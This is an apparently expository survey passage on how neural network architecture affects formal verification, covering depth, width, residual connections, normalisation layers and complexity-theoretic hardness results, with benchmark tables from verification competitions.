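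The solver did not finish on any network with more than four hidden layers when the networks had 50 neurons per layer and no L1 penalty. For the Ackley function, which has many local minima, it failed at three hidden layers. A moderate L1 penalty was enough to make almost all the networks solvable. These results don't separate the effect of depth from that of size, because each added layer also added 50 neurons.

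A modeller can also shrink the constants without changing the function. Because ReLU(c·x) = c·ReLU(x) for any positive c, this can be done by multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c. Plate and colleagues chose a factor for every neuron to minimise the total size of all weights and biases. This problem is convex in the logarithms of the factors.

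| Change to the encoding | Range u − l, ratio | Stable neurons | Time, ratio | Solved, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening, all 1,080 networks | 0.541 | +5.5 points | 0.570 | 912 and 911 |
| Rescaling, 360 networks with ordinary ReLUs | 0.388 | No change | 0.936 | 307 and 303 |
| Rescaling and tightening, the same 360 networks | 0.160 | +7.2 points | 0.467 | 299 and 303 |

Rescaling alone shrank the ranges more than tightening did but cut the time by only 6%, because it multiplies a neuron's l, u and output by the same factor. The relaxation triangle therefore keeps its shape, and the LP relaxation is unchanged except for its units. Any speedup must come from numerical effects, such as the solver's fixed tolerances, or from a different path through the search.

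The same argument applies to combining rescaling with bound tightening. Tightening a rescaled network gives the original network's tightened bounds in new units, so in exact arithmetic rescaling can't add anything. The rows cover different networks, and the 0.570 includes clipped ones, in which tightening helps less, so the better ratio of 0.467 may have little to do with rescaling. Plate and colleagues also suspect that a few exceptional cases drive the 0.467. Rescaling takes little compute and does no harm, but it is unlikely to undo the effect of depth.

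### Dropout

Networks with identical layouts can also differ greatly in difficulty. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, which forces the network to spread its work over redundant neurons. Plate and colleagues tested it on the Peaks function, expecting redundancy to make the networks harder to optimise over. The ratios below compare each network with one trained without dropout:

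| Dropout | Range u − l | Stable neurons | Linear regions | Time | Solved with and without dropout (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.8 | −20 points | 4.1 | 5.8 | 146 and 217 |
| 20% | 15.4 | −21 points | 3.5 | 4.8 | 152 and 217 |

The time ratios include only problems the solver finished for both networks, so they probably understate the slowdown. It is not obvious why 20% dropout did slightly less damage than 10%. Comparing two layouts is pointless if the training methods differ this much.

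### How much to spend on bounds

Tighter bounds take longer to compute, and the best amount of computation depends on the network's depth. In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) trained 96 digit classifiers with four layouts, including two layers of 800 neurons and ten layers of 100. They compared three kinds of bounds. The naive kind is cruder than interval arithmetic because it gives all neurons in a layer the same limit. The other two come from solving a linear program or a mixed-integer program for each bound, with up to an hour per program.

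The linear programs gave bounds close to the exact ones in most networks. The worst bound, in a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, was about twice as large as the exact one. The relative gap between the linear-program bounds and the exact bounds grew exponentially from layer to layer.

Badilla and colleagues then used the bounds in robustness queries with pixel changes of up to 0.18 and a one-hour limit, with ten images per configuration. On the shallower networks, the naive bounds worked about as well as the others. With two layers of 800 neurons, linear programs led to better results than mixed-integer programs and took much less time. On the deepest networks, the exact bounds did best. They recommend linear programs as a rule of thumb. They also suggest, but did not test, using naive bounds in the early layers, linear programs in the middle and mixed-integer programs in the deepest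 layers.

The rule applies to verification with a MILP solver, not to verifiers based on linear bound propagation. The queries also used networks trained with an L1 penalty and then pruned, which makes good bounds easier to find.

### Many narrow layers or a few wide ones

In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) reported initial experiments in which networks with many layers of a few neurons each were generally easier for their solver, Reluplex, than networks with few layers of many neurons. Reluplex represents each ReLU as a special constraint and splits it into cases only when necessary. Their result conflicts with the evidence so far, which suggests that shallow networks should be easier to verify than deep ones with the same number of neurons.

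Kuper and colleagues gave no data and did not say whether the networks had the same total number of neurons. The observation could still be right for Reluplex. A speculative explanation is that narrow layers have fewer weights, so the solver manipulates shorter equations, and that fixing a few neurons settles a large part of a narrow layer.

Grimstad and Andersson ran the closest thing to a controlled test when they planned production for an offshore oil field. Ten ReLU networks modeled the physics of eight wells and two riser pipes. In the shallow version, each well had two layers of 20 neurons and each riser two layers of 50. In the deep version, each well had four layers of 10 and each riser five layers of 20. Both versions had 536 binary variables, and every network approximated the simulator with a mean error below 1%.

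| How the bounds were computed | Shallow: bounds (s) | Shallow: main solve | Deep: bounds (s) | Deep: main solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.3 | 7.5% gap after an hour | 0.3 | No solution in an hour |
| Linear programs | 1.6 | 4.7% gap after an hour | 2.5 | No solution in an hour |
| Mixed-integer programs over earlier layers | 19 | 2,383 s | 220 | No solution in an hour |
| Mixed-integer programs over the whole network, at most 60 s each | 613 | 20 s | 3,543 | 57 s |
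| The same without a time limit | 613 | 20 s | 10,161 | 5 s |

The "gap" is the difference between the best plan found and the proven limit. With ordinary bounds, Gurobi made progress on the shallow version but could not find a valid plan for the deep one. With the best possible bounds, it solved the deep version in 5 seconds, faster than it solved the shallow one. This suggests that the deep version was hard mainly because its bounds were loose. Tightening them took almost three hours of computation, which is worthwhile only for someone who solves many similar problems with the same bounds.

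This was a single optimisation problem, not a robustness query, and Grimstad and Andersson solved it with Gurobi 8.1. The deep networks also had fewer parameters per riser (1,801 compared with 2,851), which should, if anything, have made the problem easier to solve.

Newer results for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also go against the 2018 observation. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, ran it with four branching rules on 500 queries for each of four digit classifiers, with 30 minutes per query:

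| Layout | Neurons | Solved, worst to best rule (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 layers of 20 | 400 | 130 to 192 |
| 2 layers of 256 | 512 | 369 to 407 |
| 4 layers of 256 | 1,024 | 281 to 298 |
| 6 layers of 256 | 1,536 | 240 to 254 |

The network with 20 narrow layers was the smallest of the four and the hardest to verify. The solver completed more queries even on the network with six layers of 256, which has almost four times as many neurons. However, Davis and colleagues were comparing branching rules and did not match the training or the queries across layouts. Marabou has also changed a lot since Reluplex, so the 2018 results may have been accurate for the solver of the time.

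### BASE, WIDE and DEEP

Three classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs offer a longer record. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained them for robustness, and verification researchers still use them. WIDE has the same layers as BASE with twice as many filters. DEEP keeps the filters few and adds two convolutional layers. WIDE and DEEP have nearly the same number of ReLUs:

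| | BASE | WIDE | DEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 2 convolutional, 1 dense | 2 convolutional, 1 dense | 4 convolutional, 1 dense |
| ReLUs | 3,172 | 6,244 | 6,756 |
| Inputs per neuron, by hidden layer | 48, 128, 1,024 | 48, 256, 2,048 | 48, 72, 72, 128, 512 |
| Weights (approximate) | 106,000 | 215,000 | 55,000 |

The queries ask whether a small pixel change can make the network prefer one particular wrong class. Lu and Kumar built the set with BaBSR, a branch-and-bound search that splits ReLUs and solves a linear program for every case. They compared it with MIPplanet, which hands a MILP encoding to Gurobi, and with a version of the search in which a graph neural network chooses the splits. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, reran BaBSR and MIPplanet with a limit of one hour and added a version of BaBSR that computes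 its bounds on a GPU. Each cell gives the mean time and the share of queries that timed out:

| Verifier | BASE | WIDE | DEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet, 2 hours (2019) | – | 5,855 s, 74% | 5,426 s, 61% |
| Learned splitting, 2 hours, or 1 hour for BASE (2019) | 754 s, 6% | 2,368 s, 13% | 2,309 s, 5% |
| MIPplanet, 1 hour (2020) | 2,036 s, 36% | 3,119 s, 80% | 2,997 s, 74% |
| BaBSR with linear programs, 1 hour (2020) | 1,589 s, 11% | 2,912 s, 51% | 3,007 s, 54% |
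| BaBSR with GPU bounds, 1 hour (2020) | 369 s, 6% | 891 s, 18% | 385 s, 7% |

Doubling the number of ReLUs made the queries harder for almost every verifier. For the older verifiers, DEEP is about as hard as WIDE or slightly easier. On the GPU, DEEP is clearly easier than WIDE and takes barely longer than BASE. Results were comparable in 2019 for digit classifiers with similar layouts. MIPplanet timed out on 99% of the queries for the wide network and 83% for the deep one, but on none for a base network with 1,226 ReLUs.

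The GPU matters so much because of how many sub-problems each network needs and how long each one takes. With linear programs, BaBSR solved an average of 631 sub-problems on WIDE, at about 4.6 seconds each, and 300 on DEEP, at about 10 seconds each, so the two networks took about the same total time. On the GPU, a sub-problem took about a quarter of a second on either network, so DEEP was faster to verify because it needed fewer of them.

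Newer verifiers also produce smaller trees for DEEP. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tree sizes of 896 for BASE, 877 for WIDE and 366 for DEEP when running α,β-CROWN on 500 queries spread over five networks. But of two digit classifiers with only dense layers, the deeper one had the larger tree, with a size of 2,535 for four layers compared with 163 for two. The four-layer network probably also has more neurons, so depth may not be the only cause.

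These problems have become much easier to verify. On oval22, a competition benchmark of 30 queries that descends from this data set, the strongest version of *Clip-and-Verify* proved 27 properties, out of at most 29 that could be true, in an average of 46 seconds each. An earlier version of α,β-CROWN proved 20. The published figures don't separate the networks, so they don't show whether WIDE or DEEP gained more.

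### What the comparison does not control

The way Lu and Kumar chose the queries could by itself explain DEEP's small trees, so the trees may not support the 2018 observation. For each image, they searched for a pixel change that made the query hard for BaBSR without exceeding its time limit, which was 7,200 seconds for both WIDE and DEEP. BaBSR took 4.9 seconds per linear program on WIDE and 9.6 seconds on DEEP, so it had time for about 1,470 programs on WIDE but only 750 on DEEP. A query that needed 1,000 programs could therefore enter the WIDE set but not the DEEP set.

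The numbers fit this explanation well. The linear programs take about twice as long on DEEP, and the trees are about half as large, both in the 2019 results and on the GPU in 2020. For a verifier that eliminates the time spent on linear programs, the DEEP queries are then easier. The tree sizes from 2026 may have the same bias, if the queries come from the same set or one chosen similarly.

The networks also differ in more than depth and width. WIDE has about four times as many weights as DEEP, and its dense layer takes four times as many inputs per neuron. All three networks were trained with a method that penalises loose bounds, so their bounds probably loosen less with depth than they would after ordinary training. There is only one network of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could affect the results. A fairer comparison would use several networks of each layout,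 with similar accuracy and the same pixel changes.

The time per linear program depends less on the choice of queries. DEEP has roughly half as many connections between neurons as WIDE, yet each of its linear programs took twice as long. This may be because the constraints in a deeper network link more variables to one another, as Grimstad and Andersson suggest in their own work. Depth therefore slows any verifier that solves a linear program at every step, even where the bounds stay tight. GPU bound propagation avoids most of this slowdown but still needs tight bounds, so a few wider layers remain the safer choice for a network trained without regard to verification.

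## Residual connections and normalisation layers

A residual connection, or shortcut, adds the input h of one layer to the output F(h) of a later layer, so the block of layers it spans outputs F(h) + h. Shortcuts make very deep networks easier to train, and the image networks known as ResNets consist mostly of these blocks.

A residual connection adds a block's input h to F(h), the output of the block's layers, and a MILP encodes this addition as one linear equality per neuron. Tjeng and colleagues point out that shortcuts are linear, so they need no binary variables and, like average pooling, add no relaxation error of their own. But h and F(h) depend on the same values, so a verifier that treats them as independent gets loose bounds on their sum.

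### What a shortcut does to the bounds

Take y = x − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. If x is negative, y equals x, and otherwise y is 0, so the true range is [−1, 0]. Three bounding methods give different answers:

- **Interval arithmetic** treats the two terms as independent. The first lies in [−1, 1] and the second in [0, 1], so the difference lies in [−2, 1]. To reach either end, x would need two different values at once.
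- **The LP relaxation** keeps the link between the terms. Writing r for the ReLU's output, r ≥ x gives y ≤ 0, and r ≤ (x + 1)/2 gives y ≥ (x − 1)/2, which is at least −1. The result is [−1, 0], the exact range. With several neurons, the LP would usually leave some error.
- **Linear bound propagation** adds up the coefficients that x receives along the two routes before it picks an end of x's range. The lower bound is again −1. The upper bound is 1 − λ, where λ is the slope of the line below the ReLU, so it can be anything from 0 to 1. Adjusting the slopes, as α-CROWN does, can bring it down to 0.

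The difference grows when blocks are stacked. Suppose y feeds into a second, identical block. Since y is never positive, the second ReLU is always off, and the LP bounds prove it. Interval arithmetic gives that ReLU an input range of [−2, 1], so it looks unstable, and the block's output range becomes [−3, 1]. After eight blocks the range is [−9, 1] and all eight ReLUs need binary variables, whereas with LP bounds only the first does.

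A shortcut can loosen or tighten the bounds, depending on the bounding method and on what the rest of the block computes. Interval arithmetic can overestimate the range of x − ReLU(x), but it gives the exact range if the network computes the same function without a shortcut, as −ReLU(−x). It is also exact for x + ReLU(x), because both terms are largest at the same x and smallest at the same x. Shortcuts help when a block needs to pass x through unchanged. If x can be positive or negative, a plain network needs two unstable neurons to do this, as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). When x ranges from −1 to 1, their relaxation allows any output from −0.5 to 0.5 at x = 0. A shortcut passes x through with no neurons and no error. If x is never negative, a plain network can also do this exactly, with one neuron that is always on.

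The linearizenn competition benchmark has the same structure as the first example. Its networks steer a taxiing aircraft, and the property limits how far the output may differ from a linear function of the inputs. The benchmark's designers added a shortcut from the inputs to the output to state this property. In the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues, most of the verifiers entered in this benchmark settled all 60 queries, 59 of which were true. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses bound propagation without branching, proved only 14 of the 59. The networks have only four inputs, so input splitting is an easy remedy.

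### The network with 107,496 ReLUs

The largest network Tjeng and colleagues verified was a residual network. It classifies CIFAR-10 photographs with nine convolutional layers in four blocks, followed by dense layers of 4,096 and 1,000 neurons. They verified it for pixel changes of up to 8/255, the same range its training had targeted. Of its 107,496 ReLUs, an average of 1,906 (1.8%) were unstable. Verification took a mean of 15.23 seconds per image, and the solver reached its 1,200-second limit on 0.31% of images. The solver explored at most three search nodes for 95% of the images.

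The other networks in the same study put this in context:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | Mean time (s) | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one dense layer | 500 | 298 | 312.4 | 16.45% |
| Digits, small convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 | 3.00% |
| Digits, same layout, trained on LP-based bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 6,244 | 371 | 22.4 | 0.36% |
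| Digits, large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15.2 | 0.31% |

The smallest network took 20 times as long to verify as the largest. The two digit classifiers with 4,804 ReLUs differ only in their training, and the one with 4.5 times as many unstable neurons took 39 times as long. So stability matters much more than size, but the number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain the times. The residual network has the most unstable neurons and the second-shortest time, partly because the bounds alone ruled out an average of 6.9 of the ten classes, compared with none for the network with 500 neurons.

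This is weak evidence for residual design. The study includes no plain network of similar size, and the residual network's training directly rewarded tight bounds, which probably explains most of the stability. About 89% of its ReLUs were always on, so the network was almost linear within each box. It also misclassified 72.93% of the unperturbed test images, and its verified accuracy was 22.4%.

The high error rate also makes the timings look better. A misclassified image needs no proof, because the image itself is a counterexample, so only 27% of the images could need one. About 1.1% of those timed out. If the mean time includes the misclassified images, the correctly classified ones probably took longer than 15 seconds on average.

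### Residual networks in recent competitions

The residual networks in the current competition are deeper. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses small photographs in 100 classes, has two networks with eight residual blocks each. The smaller has 17 convolutional layers and 2.5 million parameters. The larger has 19 convolutional layers and 3.8 million parameters, and is almost a standard ResNet-18. The Tiny ImageNet benchmark has a single network with eight blocks, 17 convolutional layers and 3.6 million parameters. Each benchmark consists of 200 queries with a limit of 100 seconds.

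The table combines the 2025 results from Kaulen and colleagues with the 2026 results for Tiny ImageNet from Ladner and colleagues:

| Tool | CIFAR-100, 2025 | Tiny ImageNet, 2025 | Tiny ImageNet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 64.5% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| vibecheck | – | – | 89.0% |
| Bright | – | – | 70.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 56.0% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| PyRAT | 43.0% | 51.5% | 55.0% |

In 2026, vibecheck beat α,β-CROWN by one query on Tiny ImageNet. Vibecheck was new that year, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. NeuralSAT's 2025 figures leave out five answers that the organisers counted as wrong, four of them on CIFAR-100.

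NNV had by far the best apparent result on CIFAR-100 in 2025, with reported proofs for 190 of the 200 queries, but at least 19 of those proofs must be wrong because α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the queries. The organisers penalised exactly 19 when they allowed a small numerical tolerance in checking counterexamples. The wrong proofs may come from NNV's method for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

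These shares are not verified accuracies. The benchmark's designers removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and kept some with known counterexamples (about 18% for CIFAR-100), so the remaining queries are harder than average. On Tiny ImageNet in 2026, SuperSimple found 35 counterexamples but proved no properties, while the two leading tools each proved 139. Adjusting the slopes in bound propagation was evidently not enough for these queries, and the leading tools also use branching.

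The results show that current verifiers can handle shortcuts in networks of useful depth, but they don't show whether shortcuts make verification easier. Neither competition report compares the same network with and without them. The 2026 version of SoundnessBench, a benchmark for catching verifier bugs, includes a plain network and a residual one, but the published totals combine the two. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries on VGG-16, a plain network with 138 million parameters that is much larger than the residual networks. But some of those queries change only a single pixel, so they may be far easier.

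Researchers running a matched experiment would also have to choose which properties to hold equal between networks with and without shortcuts. Removing the shortcuts from a trained network changes the function it computes, and retraining it without them may lower its accuracy or change how many neurons are stable. A ResNet might be easier to verify simply because it trains better, even if its shortcuts loosen some bounds.

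### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation keeps the values inside a network on a similar scale during training. For each pre-activation, it subtracts the mean over the current batch of training examples and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift t. After training, the network uses a fixed mean m and a fixed standard deviation d instead of those of the batch. A neuron with weights w and bias b then computes

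z = g(w·h + b − m)/d + t

Everything here except h is a constant, so the same neuron can be written with new weights and a new bias:

w′ = (g/d)w and b′ = (g/d)(b − m) + t

For example, let w = (2, −1), b = 1, m = 3, d = 2, g = 4 and t = 0.5. The new weights are (4, −2) and the new bias is −3.5. For h = (1, 1), the original neuron computes 2 before normalisation and −1.5 after, and the merged neuron computes −1.5 directly. Merging works the same way for convolutional layers, with one set of constants per filter. It adds no variables, constraints or relaxation error.

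Some ResNets normalise the sum of a block and its shortcut, but also carry the unnormalised sum forward through a later shortcut. Folding the normalisation constants into the preceding weights would then change the values on that later shortcut too. The verifier can instead keep the normalisation as a separate linear equation, which still needs no binary variable.

Merging is exact over the real numbers, but the merged network rounds differently in floating-point arithmetic, so it is sensible to deploy the merged version that the verifier checked.

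Batch normalisation can still affect verification by changing the weights learned in training. It may also improve accuracy. Two of the competition's binarised traffic-sign classifiers use it and reach 96.5% and 95.3% accuracy on German signs, while a third without it reaches 81.5%. The third also takes smaller images and has a different layout, so normalisation may explain only part of the gap.

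### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, computes the mean and standard deviation from the layer's values for the current input, even after training. Subtracting the mean is linear because the mean is a weighted sum of those values. The standard deviation changes with the input, so dividing by it is nonlinear, and no fixed set of weights can replace the division.

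The smallest case already shows the difficulty. Take a layer with two values, a and b, and let q = (a − b)/2. After subtracting the mean, the values are q and −q, and their standard deviation is |q|. Without a learned scale and shift, the first output is q/|q|, which is 1 if a is larger and −1 if b is larger. This is a step function, the hardest of the common activations to relax. In practice, designers add a small constant δ under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, so the output is

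q/√(q² + δ)

This is a smooth S-shaped curve, and with δ = 0.00001 its slope at q = 0 is about 316. Like tanh, it has no exact MILP encoding.

The numerator and denominator also depend on the same values, as the two terms of a residual sum do. If a lies in [2, 3] and b in [0, 1], then, ignoring δ, the numerator and denominator of the first output both equal q, which lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the output is always 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two ranges as independent and gets bounds of about 0.33 and 3. A verifier can enclose the squares, the square root and the division between lines, as it does for other smooth functions, but each step adds error, and the standard deviation links every value in the layer to every other.

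Layer normalisation, like a clipped activation, stops bounds from growing without limit across layers. With n values in the layer, no output can exceed √(n − 1) in absolute value before the learned scale and shift, however wide the incoming bounds are. For 64 values the limit is about 7.9, but a range of ±7.9 may still be far too wide to prove anything.

The competition's simplified vision transformers use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation, but they are still hard to verify. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled only 61.5% of the 200 queries and vibecheck 55.5%. ACT reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. Ladner and colleagues recorded ten incorrect results from ACT across the main track, so its perfect score needs confirmation.

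The two transformers classify 59.8% and 62.2% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers also simplified them in other ways and trained them for robustness, so these figures don't show how much replacing layer normalisation reduced accuracy. A designer could also subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. That version is linear and merges into the preceding weights, but a designer would need to test whether the network still trains well.

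## Worst-case hardness of small, shallow and narrow networks

The measurements so far compare particular networks, so they do not show whether restricting a network's shape, for example to a single hidden layer or very few neurons per layer, would make exact verification fast for every such network. According to complexity theory, most of the obvious restrictions would not.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. In verification, "yes" means that a counterexample exists. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

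| Restriction on a ReLU network | What may still grow | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, one output | Inputs, neurons | NP-complete |
| Only three different weight values | Inputs, neurons | NP-complete |
| One input, four neurons per layer | Layers | NP-complete |
| One input, two or three neurons per layer | Layers | Unknown |
| One input, one neuron per layer | Layers | Polynomial |
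| At most k unstable neurons, with k fixed | Everything else | Polynomial |
| Fixed number of inputs and of layers | Neurons per layer | Polynomial |
| Maximum of minima of linear functions, fixed number of inputs | Linear functions, groups | Polynomial |

### Turning a logical formula into a network

The usual proof of hardness starts from a problem called 3-SAT. An instance is a formula such as

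(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, build a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its output is

Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ max(0, 1 − sⱼ)

with one term per variable in the first sum and one per clause in the second. Here sⱼ adds up the three entries of clause j, counting x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one. A clause with at least one true entry costs nothing, and a clause with three false entries costs 1. Since |x − ½| equals max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½), the network needs two ReLUs per variable and one per clause, all in the same hidden layer. The example needs 11.

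With A, B and C true and D false, every clause holds and the output is 4 × ½ = 2. The output is only 1 if all four are false, because the first clause fails. No input gives more than 2, and the output reaches 2 exactly when the inputs describe a solution of the formula. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach 2 could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

The first sum excludes half-true values. If every input is ½, each sⱼ is 1.5 and all clauses appear satisfied, even in a contradictory formula, but the first sum is 0. The 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex contains an earlier proof of NP-completeness, but the proof's safeguard against half-true values excludes none of them. The proof also uses the counterexample itself as the certificate, without showing that a counterexample with a manageable number of digits exists. Sälzer and Lange repaired both steps, using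 the neurons' on/off pattern as the certificate.

Verification can also be hard when the weights are simple. In a separate construction with eight layers, Sälzer and Lange prove hardness for networks whose weights and biases take only the values −c, 0 and d, for any positive fractions c and d. The problem also remains hard if every neuron has at most two inputs with nonzero weights. Small filters and sparse weights can make an encoding smaller, as described earlier, but they don't guarantee easy verification in the worst case.

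### One neuron per layer

These hard networks are shallow and wide. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) instead studies how many neurons per layer it takes to make verification hard in deep, narrow networks with a single input between 0 and 1.

One neuron per layer is not enough to make verification hard. Each layer then computes max(0, ah + b) from a single number h. This function is monotone, and so is a chain of such functions. The possible outputs are therefore exactly the values between the output at 0 and the output at 1, so running the network twice answers the query. Bournez and colleagues bound the number of linear pieces by 2L + 2 for L layers. There are at most three, because a layer can only flatten one end of the graph, which leaves a single slope between two flat parts.

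With two neurons per layer, a network can compute a function that both rises and falls. For example, 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it L times gives a zigzag with 2ᴸ pieces, which is more than a million for 20 layers. Listing all the pieces is therefore impractical for deep networks, but this doesn't prove that verification is hard, because another method might not need to list them. Bournez and colleagues conjecture that verification is already NP-hard at width 2.

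### Packing many choices into one number

Bournez and colleagues encode all the variables of a formula in a network's single input. They write the input in base 4 and let each digit stand for one variable, with 1 for true and 3 for false. With two variables, "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16, and "true, true" becomes 5/16. With n variables there are 2ⁿ such numbers between 0 and 1.

Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves gaps between valid numbers, which are necessary because ReLU networks compute continuous functions. The first binary digit of a number jumps from 0 to 1 at ½, so no ReLU network can compute it for every input. In base 4, valid numbers that start with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. A network can output 1 on the lower range and 3 on the upper one, with a slope across the gap. The network then computes 4x − d to remove the leading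 digit d from x. For 7/16, this gives 4 × 7/16 − 1 = ¾, whose leading digit, 3, encodes the second variable.

The network then checks the clauses one at a time:

1. It divides a second number, the flag, by 4 and adds ¾.
2. It reads the digits in order. The first digit that makes the clause true causes it to subtract ¾ from the flag.
3. It appends each digit it has read to the end of the number, so the original input is back in place for the next clause.

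The flag ends at 0 exactly when every clause holds. For the formula (A or not B) and (not A or B), the input 5/16 gives 0. The input 7/16 gives ¾ because it encodes A true and B false, which violates the second clause. This construction needs only three neurons per layer, and the number of layers grows in proportion to the number of variables times the number of clauses.

So far the argument works only if the input is a valid encoding. A verifier has to consider every number from 0 to 1, including those with a digit 0 or 2, for which the clause check is meaningless. Bournez and colleagues therefore add a detector. In its ideal form, it outputs 1 if the leading digit is 0 or 2 and otherwise removes the digit. Repeating this n times gives 0 at the 2ⁿ valid numbers and nowhere else. A ReLU network can't reproduce this function's jumps, so the actual detector has steep ramps, which create some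 false zeros. These all lie extremely close to shorter encodings, and a filter turns them into nearly valid full-length encodings. Keeping the detector's result available until the end requires a fourth neuron in every layer.

The final output adds the detector's result to the number of failed clauses. This output reaches 0 somewhere on the interval if the formula has a solution, and is at least ½ everywhere on it otherwise. Verification is therefore NP-complete at width 4. At width 3, NP-completeness is known only when inputs are restricted to valid encodings, because the network has no room to carry the detector's result past the clause check.

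Because of the gap between 0 and ½, the hardness doesn't depend on borderline queries. Bournez and colleagues widen this gap by showing that, for a formula with m clauses, it is NP-hard to distinguish a minimum output of 0 from one of almost m/8. Unless P = NP, any bounding method that always runs in polynomial time must therefore be off by about m/8 on some width-4 network, or about 10 for a formula with 80 clauses.

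### Networks applied repeatedly

A controller runs repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues study this case with a width-4 ReLU network that maps four numbers between 0 and 1 to four new ones. The problem is to decide whether some state in a starting box can reach a target box.

The answer depends on the limit on the number of steps:

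- **The running time may grow with the number of steps itself.** The problem is NP-complete. In effect, the verifier unrolls the repeated network into one deep network.
- **The limit is a number written in ordinary digits.** A limit of 30 digits then counts as a small input although it allows about 10³⁰ steps. The problem is complete for NEXP, a class in which certificates may be exponentially long. Here the hardness is unconditional: no polynomial-time algorithm exists.
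- **There is no limit.** The problem is undecidable, so no algorithm answers every query correctly.

The proof makes the network simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. One of the four numbers stores the memory to the left of the machine's current position, using the base-4 digits 1 and 3. Another stores the machine's internal state and the rest of the memory. The third is working space, and the fourth rises permanently above 0 if the simulation reads an invalid digit. One fixed network can simulate every program because the program can be part of the starting numbers.

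Verifying a controller over a few hundred steps falls under the NP-complete case. For a guarantee without a time limit, designers can avoid the undecidable question by proving a property of a single step, for example that no step leads out of a safe set. If the system starts in that set, it stays there forever. However, a system can be safe even though nobody has found a set that proves it. The cersyve benchmark in the verification competition tests this kind of proof on control tasks with two to six state variables. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled all 12 queries and NeuralSAT settled ten.

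### Few unstable neurons, or few inputs and layers

Sälzer and Lange's certificate also implies that networks with few ReLUs are easy to verify. If a network has at most k ReLUs, a verifier can try all 2ᵏ on/off patterns and solve one linear program for each. For fixed k this takes polynomial time, however many inputs or purely linear neurons the network has. Stable ReLUs don't count towards k if the verifier can prove them stable in polynomial time, as interval arithmetic often does. The time also stays polynomial if k is at most the base-2 logarithm of the network's size, because the number of patterns is then at most the size.

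Another easy case needs few inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches between on and off along one hyperplane (a point for one input, a line for two, a plane for three). With n inputs, N hyperplanes cut the input space into at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N hyperplanes. The network is linear on each region, so one linear program per region settles the query. With 500 neurons, the limit rises from 501 regions for one input to about 258 billion for five. Once there are as many inputs as neurons, the limit is the full 2⁵⁰⁰. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use this idea to prove that verifying networks with one hidden layer takes time polynomial in the number of neurons, when everything else about the problem stays fixed.

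The method extends to deeper networks if the number of layers is also fixed. Within each region of the first layer, the second layer's neurons again switch along hyperplanes, so a verifier can list the regions layer by layer. The earlier bound on the number of regions, proportional to Wⁿᴸ for L layers of W neurons, is polynomial in W for fixed n and L.

Both conditions are necessary, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. Sälzer and Lange's 3-SAT network has one hidden layer but many inputs, and the width-4 networks of Bournez and colleagues have one input but many layers.

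A polynomial number of activation patterns can still be too many to enumerate. For an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, the region count gives a limit of about 10³⁸ patterns. This is far below the 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) conceivable patterns, but no computer could check 10³⁸ of them. Good bounds nevertheless allowed three verifiers to settle all 186 ACAS Xu queries in 2025, with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

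### Two-level lattice networks

A two-level lattice network computes N linear functions of the input and arranges them in M groups, which may overlap. It takes the minimum within each group and outputs the largest of these minima. Any continuous piecewise-linear function can be written this way, although it may need many linear functions. ReLUs can compute every step, just as they can compute max pooling.

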